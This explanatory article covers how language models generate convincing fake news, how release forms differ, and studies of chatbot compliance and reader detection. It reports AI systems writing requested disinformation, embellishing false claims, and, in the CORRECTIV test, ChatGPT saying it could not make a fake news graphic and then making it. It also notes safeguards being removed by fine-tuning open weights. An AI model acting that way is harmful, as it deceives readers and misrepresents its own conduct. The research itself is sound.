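# Language models that write plausible fake news, and decisions about releasing them

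## Fake news, language models and what it means to release one

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of text. It can write at length by repeating that prediction, and since about 2019 the larger models have been able to produce convincing false news stories, complete with headlines and quotations. Some of these stories are written at a person's request. Others appear when a person wants something true and the model makes up information it lacks. Developers have argued since 2019 about who should get such models and when. Much of that argument depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model and which kind of falsehood it hopes to prevent.

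### What a language model is

A language model calculates a probability for every piece of text that might come next. After "The minister resigned on", the probability is fairly high for "Monday" or "Friday" and close to zero for "under". The program picks one piece, adds it to the sentence and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It can write a whole article by repeating these steps. The probability measures how likely the words are to follow, so "Friday" can have a high probability even if the minister resigned on a Tuesday or never resigned.

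Language models gain the ability to write plausible fake news through training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and when it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called weights. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

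A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Most parameters are weights, and in discussions of release "the weights" usually means the whole file of learned numbers. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up about six gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without paying to train it.

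Most people use that file only through a product built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. The developer can add filters to that software to block harmful requests or answers. It can also change the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as examples of refusing to write something harmful.

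When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can record each request, refuse it, or close the account that sent it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer without the developer seeing the requests or answers. They can also easily switch off filters outside the model. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but further fine-tuning can undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models, whose weights anyone may download, have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users also keep finding wordings that get around the refusals of hosted models, but the developer of a hosted model has a chance of noticing and fixing the fault for everyone.

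### Four terms for false news

A fake news article is a false story written as journalism, whether by a person or a machine. The form matters because readers associate bylines and quoted officials with stories that someone has checked. Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood.

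A single invented sentence can be any of the last three. Suppose the sentence is "Officials in Marlow Bay closed the town beach on Tuesday after tests found sewage in the water," but the beach stayed open and the tests were clean.

- As misinformation: a resident misreads a notice about a different beach and posts the sentence to warn the neighbours.
- As disinformation: a hotel owner in the next town, who knows the beach is open, writes the sentence and circulates it to draw visitors away.
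- As a hallucination: a council clerk asks a language model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. The minutes mention water tests and give no result, and the model's summary contains the sentence.

The text is identical in all three versions, so a reader in Marlow Bay can't tell from it which one happened. The categories also overlap, since all three versions count as misinformation in the broad sense, and any of them becomes a fake news article once somebody presents it as a news report under a headline.

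Scholars define misinformation and fake news in different ways. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a research survey, reserves "misinformation" for false information that people share without malice. Its marks of fake news include intent to deceive, imitation of a news outlet's style, and use of the established channels for distributing news. Other definitions in the survey are broader; the UN refugee agency's covers any false or inaccurate information. The broader usage suits machine-written text better, because people can often establish that a story is false long before they learn who produced it or why, and if a program made the error, there may be no motive to find. A definition of fake news that required intent would exclude some of the false headlines that readers have received.

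### What people mean by an accident

Calling the harm from language models accidental conflates three situations in which different people could have prevented it. OpenAI did not build its models to write propaganda, for example, and a newspaper that prints something a model made up did not intend to mislead.

A user can abuse a general tool in ways its developer did not intend. In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, admitted to publishing an AI-written column by an author who did not exist, sent in by someone who knew what they were doing. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the supposed journalist raised no suspicion until an invoice arrived under a name that did not match. Wired had caught a purported freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

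The abuser could have prevented the deception, and so could an editor, by confirming the writer's identity before publication. The developer is less able to prevent it. A developer can refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious accounts or keep the model from the public, but it can't tell from a request for an opinion column whether the person asking intends to sign it honestly. Refusing all such requests would turn away many honest writers.

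In other cases an honest user publishes a model's error. On 14 April 2026 the New York Times ran a story quoting Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not said this; an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The passage appeared in print and stayed on the website until 1 May, when the paper replaced it with his actual words from a different speech, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

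The Times accepted responsibility for the error. Its editors' note, which the Columbia Journalism Review reproduced, said that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. That seems right, because comparing the quotation with a recording or transcript of the speech would have exposed the error. The tool's developer could have made such errors rarer, or had the tool link each quotation to its source, but could not have known that this answer would be used in a newspaper.

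In the third situation, nobody writes the false story or asks for it. In December 2024 a feature on Apple's phones that condensed news notifications turned a BBC headline into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, then charged with murdering a health-insurance executive in New York, had not shot himself. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the same feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The false headlines reached people just because they owned the phone, in notifications that seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported when the company suspended the feature.

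In this case, prevention was almost entirely up to Apple. The BBC had published an accurate headline and could only complain. Readers could have opened the full article, but summaries are meant to save people from doing that. Willison thought it irresponsible to let a language model write headlines without human review, and it is hard to see what other check was available at that stage.

A Munich court took a similar view of who is responsible for such text in a June 2026 case about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, which made the company directly liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Google is liable for its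 AI Overviews, German court rules* that this reasoning, if it holds, could apply to every AI service that answers questions. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

A newsroom that adopts an AI writing tool is partly in the reporter's position and partly in Apple's. The Sacramento Bee, for example, publishes some articles with an AI tool called CSA, and the Columbia Journalism Review found that its evening roundups had mixed up the days of the week.

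The distinction matters for release decisions because withholding a model mainly guards against deliberate abuse. It reduces honest errors only to the extent that it reduces honest use, and it would not have prevented the false BBC headline, because Apple was using its own model.

### Forms of release

"Release" can mean anything from publishing a description of a model to giving the whole thing away. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar one. For the purposes of fake news five forms are enough:

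- Nothing. The developer keeps the model to itself and may not disclose that it exists. It can change its mind whenever it likes.
- Paper only. The developer publishes a description and test results, with no way for outsiders to use the model. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with a language model called Gopher. The weights stay under the developer's control. The description does not, and a competitor who has read it can try to build something similar.
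- Hosted access. The model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website, an app or an API, which is a channel for sending requests from other software. The developer can monitor use, limit it, and cut off one user or all of them. It can undo this form of release, though it cannot take back text that users have already copied out.
- Vetted partners. The developer chooses who gets access, often outside researchers. If the partners connect to its servers, it can disconnect them. If they receive the weights, it has to rely on their discretion and their security.
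- Open weights. Anyone may download the file. The developer cannot undo this.

The last entry needs some qualification. Websites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove them, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person will still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Even people who have the file may not be able to use it. Solaiman observed that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to support the largest models, so people need to own or rent more powerful machines to run them.

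A company can control a model that runs on someone else's device. Willison understood the model behind Apple's summaries to have three billion parameters and to run on the phone itself, but Apple could still withdraw the feature because it controlled the phone's software. When a model's weights are open, control passes to whoever has the file. Open weights are not quite the same as open-source software. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and kept back the code it had used to train them.

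The forms of release listed as reversible can't always be fully reversed. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through hosted access and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Even without a leak, outsiders can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but cannot return to hosted access once the weights are out. This is the reasoning behind staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models over time, smallest first, and studies what happens between releases. It favours caution when nobody yet knows how people will use a model, but it does not settle how long to wait, and waiting has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot properly test a model that they cannot examine, and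 Solaiman worries that closed systems concentrate power in the few companies able to build them. Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language with few speakers, or work on confidential documents without sending them to anyone. If another group is about to publish an equivalent model, the delay may prevent very little harm.

On 14 February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed malicious uses the company could imagine, beginning with generating misleading news articles. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller version.

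## How a language model writes a convincing news story

A language model writes a false story the same way it writes a true one, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Whether the result reads like journalism depends largely on how the program picks each token and on the text the writer gives the model to start from. Current chatbots may decline to write the story, because developers train them to turn down some requests.

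### Choosing the next word

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each worked out from the tokens before it. For a text made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.40 after "The minister said on", and "that" has a probability of 0.50 after "The minister said on Tuesday". Then "Tuesday that" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. Each probability depends on all the earlier text, which helps a story stay consistent. If the minister speaks on Tuesday, the model will tend to date the opposition's reply to Tuesday or Wednesday.

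Searching for the most probable text, the obvious rule for a language model to follow, works badly. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it on one of the GPT-2 models using beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations going and favours those with the highest overall probability. They supplied the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model attributed the discovery to researchers at a Mexican university and then repeated the university's name over and over. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. By contrast, Holtzman and colleagues measured human text and found that it mixes predictable words with quite improbable ones.

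Picking at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, fails for a different reason. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most are poor choices at any given point. Each poor choice has a tiny probability, but these probabilities add up. If they total 1% at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one poor choice, and the model must then continue from a sentence that makes little sense. In the unicorn experiment, text generated this way described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that talked about lunch.

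Developers therefore keep some randomness and restrict it. One way is to adjust the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the program favours likely words. The model gives each candidate word w a raw score, u(w), and the program divides the scores by the temperature t before converting them into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(u(w) / t) ÷ the sum of exp(u(v) / t) over all candidates v

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the words that were already likely, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly.

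The program can also discard unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable words. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Here is what each method does to an invented set of probabilities for the word after "The minister said on":

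| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Monday | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Friday | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Thursday | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, the program adds up probabilities from the top until the total reaches 0.8. Tuesday and Monday come to 0.70, and Friday brings the total to 0.85. The program keeps those three days and divides each of their probabilities by 0.85.

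The three remaining sentences read equally well, and the program doesn't check any of them against what happened. If the minister spoke on Thursday, the program cannot write the true sentence at this setting.

Top-p's advantage over top-k is that the number of candidate words changes with the context. Hundreds of verbs can follow "The minister", so a small k makes the text bland there. Few words can sensibly follow "The minister said on", so a large k lets in nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues found that the set of words worth keeping usually ranged from one to about a thousand.

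Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a mathematical reason why this kind of cut-off works. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token the program picks has a "true probability" above zero, meaning that somebody might write it at that point. "Friday" qualifies even if the minister said nothing on Friday.

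### Steering the story

To get a particular story from a language model, a writer gives it text that the story would be likely to follow. With GPT-2, this meant typing an opening sentence or two. OpenAI described the model as "chameleon-like" because it took on the style and subject of whatever text it received. If the opening read like a wire report, the model would tend to continue in that style, with suitable officials and quotations, because it had learned from eight million web pages what usually follows such an opening.

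OpenAI found that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that about half its samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do poorly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI picked its published samples by hand but thought them fairly representative. The model's faults are mostly of historical interest now, but in 2019 a propagandist using GPT-2 would have needed somebody to read the output and throw much of it away.

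An opening sentence also gives the writer only loose control. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, pointed out that it may fail to convey what the writer wants, and that it leaves a human-written beginning on every article. They built a model called Grover that treats an article as five separate fields: the web domain of the outlet, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Grover learns their joint distribution, meaning the probability of any particular combination of the five:

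p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

Each field affects what is likely to appear in the others. A financial newspaper's domain makes some headlines more likely than others, and a date in December does the same for events.

Grover puts the fields in the order shown in the formula and marks where each one starts and ends. To write a missing field, the program lines up the fields it already has, adds the marker that opens the missing one, and samples tokens until the model produces the closing marker. Zellers and colleagues demonstrated this with an anti-vaccine story, for which they supplied a domain, a date and a headline. Grover generated the body, then an author, and then a new headline to suit the body.

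Writing the headline after the body requires a different kind of training, because the headline normally comes first and an ordinary language model only works forwards. Zellers and colleagues split the five fields of each training article at random into two groups, kept the standard order within each group, and trained the model to predict one group followed by the other. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the fields to the two groups, compared with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders of the fields. They also left out some fields at random, so that Grover would still work when a writer didn't supply them.

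The largest version of Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2, and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites. It had a perplexity of 8.7 on new articles when given the other four fields. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and a perplexity of 8 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The four fields lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 across model sizes. This improved prediction modestly, but the main benefit for a forger was being able to request a story by outlet, date and headline. For the articles they showed to readers, Zellers and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.96.

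OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that followed in 2020, needed no special fields. A writer could paste a few finished news articles into the prompt, the text a model receives, and add the headline of an unwritten one. A headline by itself might be the start of a news story, a social media post or a forum argument, but after several complete articles, the most likely continuation is another article of the same length and style. The examples change the probabilities for that one text without retraining the model.

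Chat models also removed the need for examples. Their developers fine-tune a language model on conversations in which someone asks for something and receives it, so that the likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. The writer can now name the subject, the outlet's style and the length, then ask for changes. This takes no technical skill, whether the writer is a press officer, a student or a forger.

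### Training a model to decline

A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything. In the articles it learned from, a headline is followed by a story and hardly ever by an objection to the headline, so the model is unlikely to refuse, however false the headline is.

Developers fine-tune a model to make refusals more probable. They train it on examples of refusals, and commonly also have people or other models rate alternative answers, then adjust the weights to make the higher-rated answers more likely. The model still generates a refusal token by token, like any other text, so with random sampling it may refuse a request once and fulfil the same request the next time.

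False news is hard to prevent with this training. Unlike a request for bomb-making instructions, which looks dangerous whatever the facts are, a request for an article about a minister's resignation looks the same whether or not the minister has resigned. The model has to detect that the claim is false, but its training text may have ended months before the supposed event.

Three studies that tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, show how narrow refusal training can be. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which covered many kinds of harmful requests, it was the most restrictive model, complying with 8% of them, compared with 21% for all the models together. The models declined far more often on violent crime than on specialised advice. McCutcheon and Brogly (2025), in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, asked Llama 3.1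 8B for 2,000 fake headlines, and it refused once. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), it refused none of the requests to write up fabricated claims.

McCutcheon and Brogly found the same compliance in 14 small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models produced 28,000 headlines on a single desktop computer, mostly in under a third of a second each, and refused 19 times, about 0.07% of the time. Half the requests were for absurd headlines and half for believable ones. Only 4 of the 19 refusals were for believable headlines, which are presumably more useful for deceiving people.

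That figure doesn't measure how often the models would refuse to write disinformation. The researchers' standing instructions told the models that the headlines were fictional, and many of the results were harmless, such as a new species of giant squid off Cape Town. A model that writes such headlines may still refuse to make up a vaccine scandal. The study does show that anyone with a good home computer can produce fake headlines in bulk with few refusals.

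Filters outside the model also miss many requests for false news. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, ran requests for false articles through three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's screening program. The first two flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English requests as unsafe. The third flagged 42.6%, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. But many false stories defame nobody. One test claim, that full-time jobs had been falling throughout Joe Biden's presidency, misleads readers about the economy but fits none of the program's categories.

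### How often chatbots comply

In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT to reproduce 100 false stories. The GPT-3.5 version reproduced 80 of them. Two months later, the more capable GPT-4 version reproduced all 100, according to NewsGuard's *Trotz Versprechungen von OpenAI*.

Khan and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind, this time with news articles. They collected false claims that had circulated in eight parts of the world in 2025, turned them into 440 requests, and translated each request into eight languages. They gave these to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both released in 2024, and native speakers judged whether each model had written the article or declined.

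Both models usually complied. Llama complied least often for American claims in English, at 68%, compared with 96% to 100% for claims about several non-Western regions. Compliance also varied by language. On claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. The most likely explanation is that developers do most of their safety training in English, though GPT-4o refused unusually often in Igbo, which has much less training text than the other languages.

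The researchers then swapped other countries' names, politicians and cities into the claims and gave them to Llama, which produced 669,280 responses. In English, its compliance rate ranged from about 65% for claims about Australia and the United States to 83% for Eswatini, and was generally higher for poorer countries. This result is harder to interpret. One claim concerned cases of Marburg virus, a rare and deadly disease found mainly in Africa. That claim is more plausible about some countries than others, and may even be true of a few. Part of the difference could come from the model responding to plausibility, rather than from differences in how well its training protects each country.

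The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests social media posts rather than articles. Each week the researchers draw 50 damaging claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, leaving out any that an automated fact-check finds true. They ask each of 17 models, in four different wordings, to write posts supporting the claims. They use another model to judge the results, and its judgments matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

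A model counts as complying if its post keeps the harmful claim or makes it worse. In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Complied on state-backed claims | Complied on harmless facts | Made the claim worse |
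|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62 | 96 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 | 2 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 62 |

A model's developer matters more than its size. Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all complied at least 87% of the time. They also tended to embellish, so a propagandist using one can get new falsehoods without asking for them. Given a claim about pathogens, one model added an accusation that somebody was turning them into weapons.

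The control results suggest that some of the safest scores come partly from general caution about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 30% of the harmless facts, often because it added unrequested advice about journalism, which the judging model counted as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in about a third of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. Whether that is better than refusing depends on how useful a milder post is to the propagandist.

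Low compliance can also reflect censorship. The researchers also tested factual statements critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with 18% of these, compared with 96% of the harmless facts. A model that avoids a subject for political reasons may therefore look safe when tested on propaganda about that subject.

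Even the most cautious models refuse only some kinds of false story. Claude Sonnet 5 complied with 10% of the state-backed claims in the test by Quelle and colleagues. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, however, it refused just 13 of 540 requests to write up a fabricated claim. Claude Opus 5 refused 3, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.5, refused none. That study then measured how often models recommended something that doesn't exist, so its claims probably looked more like bad consumer advice than propaganda. Models may be less likely to refuse a false story that doesn't resemble a known campaign.

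Press coverage of such tests does not always make clear what the testers asked for. In *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, an August article for the technology site Digital Trends, Sood (2026) reported that leading chatbots still produced convincing fake articles and that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate. But CORRECTIV, the German investigative newsroom that ran the tests, had asked for images, namely social media graphics and screenshots that appeared to come from real news organisations. The results are much better evidence of how well chatbots imitate a broadcaster's branding than of how readily they write false articles.

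CORRECTIV tested whether chatbots would make fake news graphics from eight false claims, including the resignation of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and a Russian declaration of war. According to Schäfer's *Fake News*, the test concentrated on Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, with spot checks on other outlets. ChatGPT made most of the fakes immediately, and they were the most realistic. In one case it replied that it could not make a graphic presenting an unsupported claim as real news, but made it anyway. Gemini also complied, with cruder results. Microsoft's Copilot added a small label marking the image as AI-made, and Meta AI would not include the false claim, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*.

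ChatGPT imitated the German outlets but not the New York Times or the BBC. When CORRECTIV asked about the difference, OpenAI did not explain it, but said that it was continually improving its safeguards and that its policies forbid deception. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, with better protection for American and English-language targets. CORRECTIV warned that other wordings or outlets might produce different results.

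Models seem to produce fewer false news stories when they can check the claims. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three voice assistants for NewsGuard by asking them to read out false claims in the style of a radio report. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time, which NewsGuard attributed to its access to reliable news sources. Khan and colleagues found that having a model look up evidence before answering cut its output of false articles by up to 53%. The benefit varied across languages and regions because a model can only look up corrections that have been published.

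## Whether readers notice, believe or are persuaded

Since 2019, researchers have shown machine-written news to thousands of people and asked them whether a machine wrote it, whether it is credible, and whether they agree with its claims. People can answer these questions differently for the same article. Someone may guess that a program wrote a match report and still believe the score. Someone else may think a journalist wrote a story and not believe it, or distrust a website and still come to agree with its main claim. An experiment on one of these questions can't answer the others, but people often cite results about authorship as evidence that readers will be fooled.

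### Telling machine text from human text

The most quoted figure on whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote an article comes from a test that OpenAI ran on GPT-3 in 2020. The researchers took 25 headlines and subheadings from Newser, a site that summarises the news, and had eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, write a story of about 200 words for each. A program selected and formatted the results, so nobody could pick out the best ones. For each version, about 80 Americans read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. The researchers excluded the "don't knows" and counted what share of the other answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

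The researchers also built a deliberately bad model, with extra randomness and no sample articles to imitate, to check that people were paying attention. Accuracy was 86% on the bad model, 76% on the smallest GPT-3, 60% on the version with 6.7 billion parameters and 52% on the largest. The margin of error on the last figure ran from 49% to 54%, so readers did about as well as they would have by guessing. Longer articles didn't help them much. With articles of about 500 words, modelled on Reuters stories, accuracy was 88% on the bad model and again 52% on GPT-3.

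Readers' accuracy varied widely between articles, from 12% for a story about a split in the United Methodist Church to 61% for one about an actor's tuxedo. Accuracy on the tuxedo story was no higher even though a television presenter in it tells the actor three times in a row that he can change his mind.

Practice helps people spot machine-written text, at least from older models. For *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues had students on an artificial intelligence course play a detection game. Players saw a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. It began with human writing and usually switched to a language model's at some point, and they had to say where. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Only the students who received a guide to typical machine errors, and extra course credit for a high score, improved as they played.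 But training seems to help less as models improve. In earlier experiments that Dugan and colleagues reviewed, trained readers reached 71% accuracy on one GPT-2 model but only about 55% on GPT-3.

In some rounds of the game, a real news article switched to a different real article, chosen at random. The researchers expected players to find these rounds trivial, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 because they either missed the switch or reported one before it happened. The average across the whole game was 2.08. Some of the failures in these experiments are therefore due more to how people read than to how well the model writes.

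*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), the largest recent study, found that people could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. Using a website called JudgeGPT, 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of short news texts. They rated each text on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate", so they could call a text machine-written without also calling it false. The machine-written texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Average ratings for authorship did not differ significantly between human and machine text (p = 0.38, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time).

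This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so if the judgments divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing. A comparison with so few would miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) roughly four times in ten. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum of 5 texts per person and a median of 12, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is an average of 2.2 each.

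The shortage of human text also makes it harder to interpret the study's finding that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately. Because nearly all the texts were machine-written, anyone who attributed every text to a machine would have scored well. Familiarity may make people better at judging authorship, or it may just make them more suspicious.

Loth and colleagues found no significant difference between the six models, and concluded that small open-weight models now write as convincingly as large hosted ones. That would matter a good deal for release decisions, but an earlier, smaller analysis gave a different result. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which analysed 918 ratings from 154 people, reported that GPT-4's writing seemed far more human than any other model's.

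OpenAI's test of GPT-3 is still the more reliable result, despite its age, because its margin of error was narrow and it included plenty of human text. Newer models write better than GPT-3 did, so untrained readers are unlikely to do much better than chance now.

### Finding it credible

When Zellers and colleagues tested Grover, their news-writing model, they compared four classes of article, with 100 articles in each: real news, Grover's versions of the same stories, articles from propaganda sites, and Grover's rewrites of those. Three paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored each article from 1 to 3 for style, sense and overall trustworthiness.

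Grover's news scored lower than the real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda. Average trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Raters judged whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that Zellers and colleagues said emphasised style. Grover had learned to write from news sites, so its propaganda unsurprisingly sounded more like a newspaper. Its articles also matched their headlines less closely, scoring 2.64 out of 3 for consistency against 2.85 for the human-written propaganda, so some of the extra trust might come from what Grover left out.

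Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran similar studies on GPT-2 in 2019, while OpenAI was deciding whether to release the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes the early results. The researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times report about North Korea's anger over the seizure of one of its cargo ships. They generated about 20 continuations at each of three model sizes and kept the most readable three or four. Readers called the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models, the figure was around 75%, about the same as for the real article.

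Hand-picking was a reasonable way to imitate a propagandist with time to spare, but it did not remove much nonsense. The research was published as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). Its methodological *Appendix* (2020) gives examples of the obvious errors that the researchers meant to screen out, including a congressional committee that doesn't exist and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the smallest model's stories that readers saw. A third story from that model had an ambassador talking about "legitimate game-show celebrations". Such stories were probably easier to believe because each began with one or two real sentences from the Times, and because few readers know much about North Korean shipping.

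Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same article, and a program stripped out advertisements and other debris. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings, which gives a total between 3 and 12, and rescaled it to run from 1 to 10. That amounts to subtracting 2, so the scores are easy to convert back:

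| GPT-2 model | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 | Average rating per question, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 | 2.97 |

Even when the stories weren't hand-picked, the typical reader rated the largest model's close to 3 out of 4. The difference between the two largest models' ratings was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took this into account when it released the last model.

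The readers' comments help explain the high scores. Some people noticed mistakes or missing sources and still rated the story as credible because the events seemed plausible. One wrote that it sounded like something Trump would let happen, and another that it fitted how North Korea behaves. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that people often explain inaccuracies away. They also concluded that this narrowed the gap between model sizes, because the larger models improved mainly in accuracy, which affected credibility less than believability did. However, one reader pointed out that a story describing two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea made no sense.

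Several people suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. Few of them would have known in 2019 that a machine could write an article, so the lack of such comments is poor evidence about whether readers today would suspect one.

Kreps and colleagues summed up their research by saying that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine text from human text. In their first experiment, however, they asked participants whether the story was credible and whether they would share it, but not who or what had written it. Readers could recognise machine text and still find it as credible as human text, so equal credibility does not show that they failed to recognise it. One of the three researchers, Miles Brundage, worked for OpenAI, which supplied early access to the model.

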